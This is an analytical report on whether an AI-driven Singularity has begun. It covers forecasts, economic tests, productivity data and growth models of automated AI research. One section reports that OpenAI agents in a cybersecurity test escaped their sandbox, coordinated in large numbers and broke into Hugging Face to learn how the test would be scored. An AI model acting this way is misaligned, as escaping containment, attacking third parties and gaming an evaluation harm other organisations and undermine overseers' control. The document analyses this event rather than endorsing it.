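Patel's prediction still places the decisive step in the future. So do two forecasters whom Patel (2026) interviewed in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50 per cent, and Ege Erdil about 20 per cent, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Wang also wrote that models were "going to be" intelligent enough, and later added that "this path is not inevitable." Some informed people believe, because of the mathematics,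 that a self-sustaining acceleration is close, which is a weaker claim than saying it has begun.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Some people saw another sign of the Singularity in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for information about how OpenAI would score the test. Musk made his July declaration in reply to a post that mentioned the break-in.

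Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the break-in did not prove that the Singularity had begun. People had set the agents' task, and OpenAI was able to shut the agents down. Jackson thinks that in a Singularity, AI would also set its own goals and be able to sustain itself.

The first part of this reply is persuasive. The agents overcame a restriction to get a better result on a test, not to build a better AI. The break-in is therefore evidence about control, but hardly any evidence of a feedback loop. The evidence about control is itself mixed, because OpenAI could stop the agents, but only after they had attacked another organisation.

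Jackson's own definition is too strict, however, because Good's argument doesn't require a machine to choose its own goals. OpenAI wants an automated researcher that works on tasks people give it, and such a system could set off an intelligence explosion while doing exactly as it was told. People set the task that led to the break-in, which is a good reason not to treat it as a rebellion, but we can infer little from this about whether AI progress is accelerating.

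### An explosion of societies

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) think the debate so far is almost certainly wrong to assume that a Singularity would come from a machine that makes itself more intelligent. The three, who all belong to a Google research team, argue that intelligence has always grown through new forms of social organisation. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was."

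Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside AI models. In experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason at length before answering, they found that the models produced something like a debate between several points of view, using each to question and correct the others, and did not improve simply by thinking for longer. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and encouraging the debate made their answers more accurate. Agents can also copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results. The researchers expect billions of people and even more agents to work together in shifting groups, and conclude that in this sense "the intelligence explosion is already here."

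This fourth meaning of "begun" is generous. A debate inside a model and a person directing several agents are both new ways of organising thought, but neither shows that AI progress is speeding up. But the essay does correct the common assumption that the start would involve one exceptional machine. Good's argument works just as well if the designer is a thousand ordinary agents that together do better research than any human team. The agents in the July break-in had already organised themselves on about that scale, though for a different purpose.

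If Evans and colleagues are right, an intelligence explosion may also begin without any single person deciding to start it, because it would grow out of many arrangements between people and agents. They think policies aimed at a single supreme machine may try to prevent something that will never exist, and they would rather see governments build institutions in which AI systems check one another. But an explosion with many participants can still depend on a few people, because a handful of companies train the leading models and the agents run on computers that somebody owns and can switch off. All the agents in the July break-in, for example, belonged to OpenAI.

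### A Singularity that ended in 1918

The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks the Singularity has already begun and ended. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a short blog post, Shalizi (2010) identifies it with the industrial revolution and says that it "was over by the close of 1918." The post finds the usual signs of a Singularity in that period. Technology grew exponentially, in ways that even geniuses could not predict. Railways and telegraphs overcame old limits of distance, and ordinary life changed beyond recognition. Markets and bureaucracies were vast, inhuman systems that processed information, kept expanding, and treated the people inside them with indifference.

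The post is half a joke, but the economic historian Brad DeLong takes up the idea in an account of how work and home life have changed since 1750. In his account, a first stage, up to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and a second, up to 2010, set the patterns.

Vinge gave a reason to reject the comparison a few months before Shalizi's post. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) wrote that a Singularity would differ in kind from the industrial revolution and the invention of farming, because the most intelligent participants afterwards would be beyond human understanding. Shalizi could reply that no nineteenth-century factory owner understood the whole market either, and the story of the Sumerian scribe supports that reply. But an AI system may be able to design a better AI system, and Good's argument depends on this feedback through machine intelligence. Shalizi's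 candidate lacks it, because a market cannot design a better market.

The comparison does undermine one common argument that a Singularity has begun. Clark said the coming changes would feel "confusing and disorienting", and Kahn writes of technology that seems to be moving too fast to control or understand. Someone who moved from a village to Manchester in 1840 could have said much the same about steam power. Such feelings are evidence of rapid change, but people also had them when no machine was doing research.

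## The case that it has not begun

Most people who deny that a Singularity has begun accept that AI is still improving. Some argue that today's systems lack an ability that a Singularity requires. Others accept that AI may help build better AI, but they expect the world outside the laboratories to change slowly or point out that the economy does not appear to be growing explosively.

### Models that cannot change themselves

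Within a week of Altman's July statement that we are in the singularity, Riemer and Peter (2026), two researchers at the University of Sydney, published a reply, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They point out that a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, are fixed by the time anyone uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was therefore unchanged afterwards. To make it more capable, people would have to train it again, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy.

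Riemer and Peter accept that AI helps with some of this, for instance by generating training data or writing code. But they say people start each of these loops and supply the goals. Even when an agent works on a task for hours, other software has to store the goal and feed it back to the model at every step, because the agent does not hold it internally.

The facts are right, but Good's argument requires only a machine that can design a better one, not a machine that changes itself. Progress accelerates if each model helps a company build the next one faster, even though no model learns while it runs. In the same way, toolmakers have long used lathes to make parts for more accurate lathes. A company can also train the next model on records of what the last one did, so the lessons of a run can be kept even though the weights stayed fixed.

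Learning from its own experience would not be enough for an AI to start an intelligence explosion either. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times. In days it made progress that would take a person a lifetime. This did not lead to an explosion because getting better at Go did not make the system better at designing AI.

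When people at AI companies talk about recursive self-improvement, they usually mean improvement across a series of models. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said in early 2026 that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is "a present phenomenon", according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. Claude was then writing 70 to 90 per cent of the code used to develop Anthropic's future models. Hardly anyone disputes Hubinger's claim in that broadest sense. Jack Clark had been more exact a few months earlier, writing that AI was not yet improving itself but was improving "bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

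The human role in the loop is a better reason to doubt that the Singularity has begun than the fixed weights are. According to Scientific American, people still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress. Like the compulsory wait Amodei proposed, this work limits how often a new generation can appear. But each generation could still bring a larger improvement than the last, with no more people involved.

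Riemer and Peter also object to the idea that machines will "surpass" people, because there is no single scale on which to compare them. AI drafts contracts better than nearly all people but fails at things any child can do. Chalmers had already answered a version of this objection by noting that one ability would be enough, if it was the ability to build better systems. A model that is very bad at tying shoelaces could still be very good at AI research.

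Their argument is strongest against the claim they set out to refute. They use Vinge's definition, in which people can no longer predict or control what happens, and Altman used the word without qualification. As long as people choose the goals and can decline to start the next training run, a Singularity in that sense has not arrived. The argument does not rule out that AI is speeding up its own development.

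### Fast inventions and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect the world to change slowly even if AI research were accelerating. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution, so "normal" does not mean trivial.

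They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages, each with its own pace. Researchers develop new methods, which can take only months because a laboratory can test an idea on its own computers. Companies then turn the methods into products, as they turned language models into coding agents. Early users find out by trial and error what the products are good for. Finally, organisations rearrange themselves and governments rewrite laws, which takes decades because many people have to agree and some of them lose from the changes.

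Narayanan illustrated the last stage with factories in a July 2026 lecture to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and gained little. The gains came from bringing power to each machine separately, which let owners lay out the factory around the assembly line. This took 40 years to work out and required new ways of training and hiring, as well as new labour laws. Narayanan thinks this stage has not really begun for AI, even in software engineering.

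Unreliability slows adoption too. An AI agent that scores 70 per cent on a test may succeed every time on 70 per cent of the tasks, or it may fail unpredictably on any of them. A company can leave the first kind of agent unsupervised on the tasks it always completes, but it has to check everything the second kind does. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability in models released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

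The work that AI speeds up may also be a small part of a job. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of software engineering to begin with. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the job would go only one and a half times as fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust most evidence that people are adopting AI at record speed. "Deployment is not diffusion," they write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

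### Whether self-improvement would be an exception

In the same newsletter in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, by which they meant something stronger than AI that helps its makers. They also thought recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on powerful AI lie outside the system, where better technical design cannot remove them. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement.

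By July 2026, Narayanan was taking the possibility more seriously and asked the audience to suppose that a company managed it within a year. The result might be only a program that tries thousands of small changes and keeps those that work, which researchers have had for a long time. At the other extreme, it might replace the creativity of everyone in the world who works on AI. Narayanan expects early versions to improve what a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. Real-world testing would still delay the results of either kind of system. New medical treatments, for example, need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

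Narayanan said in the lecture that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka" moments of human science, with a few exceptions in narrow fields. That claim has held up badly, because the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with its completely new construction, came three months later. Narayanan could reply that AI should do best in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. But inventing the construction was creative work, and the proof shows that people can sometimes check the result of creativity without knowing how to test for creativity itself.

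The main weakness of the diffusion argument here is that AI research faces fewer of these barriers than almost any other work. A company that builds a coding agent can use it the same day, without a customer's agreement or a regulator's approval, and its staff understand the product better than anyone. Narayanan told the researchers that the question of how to adapt was "hitting our community first". So a hospital's slow adoption of AI doesn't show that the research loop is slow too.

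The argument is stronger as a warning about what would follow. People could lose their ability to follow or steer AI research inside a few companies while hospitals, courts and factories carried on much as before. Whether to call that a Singularity is partly a matter of definition, but it would be much narrower than the event Vinge described. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the people who choose how to use AI have more influence over its effects than the people who choose to build it. That is reassuring only as long as an AI system has to be adopted by others before it can affect them, and Hugging Face had not adopted the agents that broke into it.

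The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reaches a related conclusion in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that self-improvement is real and that AI tools are abruptly changing research jobs, but denies that this leads to a sudden take-off.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to tell whether an economic singularity is approaching. He used the term for a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth rise sharply and keep rising. He thought that reaching it depended on how easily information technology could replace other inputs, especially human labour.

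Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a simple version of such a model, output is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

L is labour and K is capital, where better machines count as more capital. Suppose both start at 1 and each earns half of all income, and that capital then grows a thousandfold while labour stays the same.

- If σ is 1.25, machines replace people fairly easily. Output grows about 96-fold, and capital's share of income rises from 50 to 80 per cent.
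- If σ is 0.8, machines need people to work with. Output grows only about eightfold, and capital's share falls to 15 per cent. Output could never grow more than 16-fold, however many machines there were, because labour would hold it back.

In a typical simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1.25 and assumed that technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year, as Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* explains. Growth then speeds up even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Because the acceleration is gradual, the tests, which cover six quantities, could give decades of warning.

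| Quantity | If a singularity is approaching | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Machines add output without adding hours of work |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Machines do more and more of the work |
| Price of capital goods | Falls faster | Computing, which keeps getting cheaper, makes up more of them |
| Capital compared with output | Rises | Capital accumulates faster than the economy grows |
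| Information technology's share of capital | Rises | Investment moves to what is improving fastest |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Each worker has more machinery to work with |

Four of the six measures Nordhaus examined were moving away from a singularity. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing. The other two, the shares of capital and of information technology, were rising, but very slowly. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary, interprets this as not before 2100.

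The data came from before ChatGPT, so the tests need repeating. The mechanism they test for also differs from Good's. In the simulation, growth accelerates because machines replace workers throughout the economy, while technology improves at a constant 10 per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the rate of improvement would rise. The tests could therefore be negative during an intelligence explosion in AI research, or positive in an economy where AI never helped to build better AI.

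### The economy in 2026

American productivity growth has picked up since then. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures are erratic, and the bureau had estimated this one at 3.6 per cent a month earlier. Over the whole year the increase was 2.4 per cent. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 per cent since 1947. Productivity growth is therefore no longer moving in the wrong direction on Nordhaus's first test, but it is close to its average since the Second World War.

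Workers' share of output was 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Capital's share has therefore risen, as the model predicts, although many things besides AI can lower workers' share, which remains far from zero. After inflation, hourly pay rose by only 0.7 per cent over the year.

Business use of AI is rising steadily. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was about 41 per cent. Older figures are much lower partly because the bureau used to ask only about producing goods and services. Another change may complicate comparisons. Since 19 October, because of an executive order, the bureau has asked firms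 whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

Other measures give higher figures because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with data from Ramp, which handles business payments. In September 55.9 per cent of the firms in Ramp's sample paid for an AI product. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisations regularly used AI, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

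Far fewer see a financial effect. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent reported any effect of AI on operating profit. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Sixty-nine per cent of firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

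*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7 per cent of firms in the Census Bureau's survey for the winter of 2025–26 said AI had not changed how many people they employed, a slightly larger share than two years earlier. But an average can hide effects on a few industries. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs finds AI's impact on the labour market "increasingly visible", particularly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Employers have blamed AI for 208,000 job cuts since May 2023, though some may be making excuses. Narayanan, who has examined such cases with colleagues, says that in every one the company was under financial pressure and found it more convenient to blame AI.

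Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman weighs those cuts against 319,000 new jobs in data-centre construction. So AI's largest measured effect on employment may be to create construction jobs. Those jobs are a sign of a boom, but like Stripe's figures, they do not show that AI is improving AI.

### Why the statistics might be late

An explosion confined to AI research would hardly show in any of these figures at first. If AI development made up 0.5 per cent of a country's output and doubled in a year with the same staff, national productivity would rise by an extra half a percentage point. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the latest annual increase from 2.1 to 2.4 per cent, so the doubling would add little more than an ordinary revision does.

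In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball expects something like this. He thinks automated research could make AI improve dramatically faster without most of the public or most policymakers really noticing, especially in the early stages. Commentators would then say that the promised breakthrough had come to nothing.

This reply is reasonable, but it could explain away any lack of evidence unless its supporters say how long the delay should last. The same invented example suggests a limit. If AI development kept doubling every year, it would add about half a point to national productivity in the first year, one point in the second, two in the third and four in the fourth, provided statisticians counted better AI as more output. The fourth-year gain would be too large to mistake for a revision. The Collisons date the Singularity to 1 January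 2026. If they mean an explosion of roughly this size, and productivity is still growing at 2 or 3 per cent in 2030, they will have been wrong about when it started or how much it would matter.

Slow adoption could keep national productivity figures ordinary for longer, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, so AI research itself offers a more direct test. Suppose AI takes on much more of a company's research over several generations of models, while the company's staff and computing power stay the same. If new models still arrive at the same intervals and each improves on the last by no more than before, the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration. That result would count against an explosion whatever happened to national productivity, and researchers could observe it without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise. Cunningham and colleagues made an early attempt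 at this kind of test and estimated that the feedback is still too weak.

### Who gains from the announcement

Riemer and Peter refer to "the kind of systems Sam Altman sells". Talk of a new era can attract investors and make customers worry about being left behind. They also think that describing OpenAI's agents as having gone rogue helps the company, because it makes the technology sound impressive and excuses the engineers whose closed test environment had a hole in it.

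A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker has an interest in making it, but that interest is not evidence that the claim is false. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that an explosion has begun, and that a company's chief executive would announce one with a probability of 90 per cent if it had begun and 60 per cent if it had not. After the announcement, our estimate should rise to about 14 per cent. If the chief executive were equally likely to make the announcement either way, it should stay at 10 per cent. It should fall only if the announcement were more likely when no explosion had begun.

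Some statements from the companies are also hard to explain as advertising. One leading laboratory wrote in June that slowing AI development effectively, if it were possible, "would likely be a good thing" (quoted in mtslive's *6/4*, 2026). A company that only wanted to sell AI would have little reason to invite limits on making it. The critics have interests too, though much smaller ones. Riemer and Peter direct an executive education programme, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book.

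The speakers' vested interest should matter most where outsiders cannot check the evidence. A computer can verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis regardless of what Anthropic hopes to gain from it. But the figure for how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes comes from the company, as does most of the information about how much faster its researchers now work.

The point about excuses also applies to responsibility for a Singularity. If one has already started and we are "past the event horizon", as Altman wrote in 2025, then nobody has to justify starting it. A company that says this while planning its next training run is describing something it is still choosing to do as if it had simply happened.

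## When AI-assisted research would become self-sustaining

AI research could keep accelerating without more people or chips only if better AI added to the research effort faster than discoveries became harder to make. Economists have long studied this growing difficulty in fields such as farming, medicine and chip-making, where steady progress has required more and more researchers because the easier discoveries came first. Several economists now apply their models of this pattern to AI, where research produces systems that can also do research.

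### From a growth equation to a threshold

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much compute to reach the same capability. A simple model of its growth is

dA/dt = k × A^p

The possible versions of Kurzweil's curve followed the same equation. The power, which measures the strength of the feedback, is now called p, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. Each doubling of A multiplies the speed by 2^p, but the next doubling requires twice the increase in A, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

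| p | Successive doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | A grows exponentially |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Growth accelerates, and A reaches infinity after about 41 months |

To find p, economists start from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

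Here L is the number of researchers, δ is how productive each one is, and λ is how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, A rises by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

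Now suppose that AI does all the research. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The number of researchers is then L = C × A, where C is the amount of compute, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = (δ × C^λ) × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, the part in brackets is a constant, like k, so the power is p = 1 + λ − β. The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Both p and r are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so the conditions p > 1 and r > 1 are the same.

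Away from that threshold, p and r can differ considerably. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is 2 but p is 1.3. The symbols are easy to confuse because Ord uses r for the power, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio, as this report does.

In this model, AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. The model may still provide a useful lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would help more than adding researchers.

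### How large r seems to be

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing past gains in algorithmic efficiency with past growth in research effort, as Epoch AI describes in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r was about 1.5.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made this comparison for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. For language models, they put a 90 per cent probability on a value between about 1.1 and 3.2. The ranges for the other two fields are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, so r could easily be below 1 in those fields.

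Chan and colleagues average the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and p = 1.39. They therefore calculate that each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, since 2^(−0.39) is about 0.76. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then efficiency has risen about 500-fold and is growing more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

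The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research, and the calculation leaves out limits on compute and data. It is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI that matched top researchers needed no more compute than current systems.

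The result is very sensitive to r. If β were 1 and r were 0.9, the nine doublings would take four and a half years, and efficiency would end up growing at about half its initial rate. The speed also depends on λ and β separately. If both were half as large, r would stay the same, but a tenfold acceleration would take 32 months instead of 17.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of research, as if they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call estimates of this kind unrealistic. They think the data are too poor to measure λ and β separately, but hope that their ratio is more reliable.

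Counting papers also misses ideas from other fields. For example, many language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count of research effort would show slower growth, which would raise r. Chan and colleagues point to an error in the opposite direction. Compute grew very fast in the years the data cover, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on bigger computers. If so, r would be lower with fixed compute.

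Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort using OpenAI's compute and staff from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. If compute makes up two-thirds of research effort and staff one-third, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, so r was slightly below 1. The estimate of r for the same technology can therefore fall above or below the threshold of 1, depending on how one measures research effort.

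### What could hold the loop back

The estimates of r already account for diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues discuss four other things that could slow the loop: limited compute, limited data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time.

Compute may be the most serious constraint, because AI researchers need it for experiments. Suppose again that compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third. If AI makes the number of researchers eight times as large but compute stays the same, the effort only doubles, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Under this assumption, Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below 1, too low for software alone to sustain an acceleration.

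But extra researchers might replace experiments more or less easily than this. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of a model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers. In one version, labour can readily replace compute. In the other, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and extra researchers achieve little without extra compute. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If AI improved these predictions, experiments would not have to grow so much.

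Software progress could also accelerate greatly before a shortage of compute stopped the acceleration. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case in which labour and compute are fairly poor substitutes. In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times, which would still fit a year of progress at today's pace into about 12 days.

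Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case where capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by either T or algorithm quality, A, whichever is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T rises too. There is evidence that progress has favoured large models, though not to this extent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that favour large models because they expected to have ever more compute. AI researchers working with a fixed amount could look for algorithms that suit it.

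Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of AI progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems have overcome this shortage by learning from their own successful attempts. The same method should work for the parts of AI research that a computer can check quickly, but less well in fields such as biology.

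If AI can do only part of the research, progress may come in spurts. For example, a training process might have two steps that each use half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one step to almost nothing and people make no progress on the other, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Some steps also have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a piece of code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity and so can never run more than twice as fast.

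They also report a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 in labour for each extra 1 per cent of speed.

Such bottlenecks matter less if automation keeps spreading. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) that growth could still become explosive if AI took over the remaining tasks fast enough. In a simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, their equations reach a singularity within six years. Part of the acceleration comes from higher economic output, which pays for more research.

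Hardware could help as well. Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or helps to produce more chips. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The two hardware loops seem more likely to sustain an acceleration, but they are slower because they depend on factories that take years to build.

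### Why the length of a generation matters

Taken literally, the equation behind the 17-month calculation reaches infinite efficiency about 19 months after full automation. One reason to distrust this result is that, in the equation, each improvement immediately speeds up the next. In reality, people or AI systems have to develop an improvement, train a model with it and deploy that model, which can take months. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

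Suppose A starts at 2 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If improvements take effect continuously, A reaches infinity in half a year. If they take effect once a year, A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, but it remains finite after any number of years.

Ord proves that A can reach infinity by some definite date only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even if there are infinitely many generations.
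- The gains add up to an infinite total.

Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If generations take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many fit in before any given date. If they take 1/2 year, 1/4 year, 1/8 year and so on, they add up to one year, so infinitely many fit into that year.

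Larger gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, yet A never reaches infinity. In another, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and A does reach infinity even though each generation adds just 1/n to it.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of such a process in 1985. At the time, computing speeds were doubling about every two years. Suppose that AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, which takes two years, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4, speeds become infinite after four years.

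If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip, the first four doublings still take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, but every later one also takes 0.25 years.

| Time since the start | Speed without a minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.75 years | 16 times | 16 times |
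| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 times |
| 10 years | – | About 537 million times |

With the minimum, speeds never become infinite, but they eventually rise 16-fold every year. If AI capability grew like this, people might lose control of it long before the difference between the two columns mattered.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could fall arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements are quick, such as changing the software that lets a model use tools, but repeating them brings limited gains while the model stays the same. Better training methods take months, and new chip-making equipment can take decades. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient and could keep making them faster. This is a good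 argument that generation times could fall a long way, but not that they could fall without limit.

Adding more researchers would not remove the limit either. Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading figure behind the first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

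According to Ord, an explosion would probably have several phases. Growth is roughly exponential while people do the research. It accelerates as AI shortens each generation, then settles into a much faster exponential once generations can get no shorter. Finally, it levels off as the room for improvement runs out. The acceleration might be over quite soon, but the fast exponential phase after it could be more dangerous. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress.

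### How close the loop is to the threshold

All of this assumes that AI does the whole job, but people still do much of it. Whether the loop can already sustain itself therefore also depends on how much a better AI system adds to the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by x, the percentage rise in research effort that comes from a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency. The acceleration is self-sustaining if r × x is above 1. In the simple model with full automation, doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so x is 1 and the condition is just r > 1. While AI does only part of the work, x is usually lower.

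The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into a single score. They derive their 15 per cent threshold in three steps.

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Their growth rates are equal, so r is about 1.
2. A model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute becomes 2.7 times as large. (The exact multiple is the mathematical constant e.) If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
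3. For r × x to reach 1, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1 per cent. One full point must therefore raise it by about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

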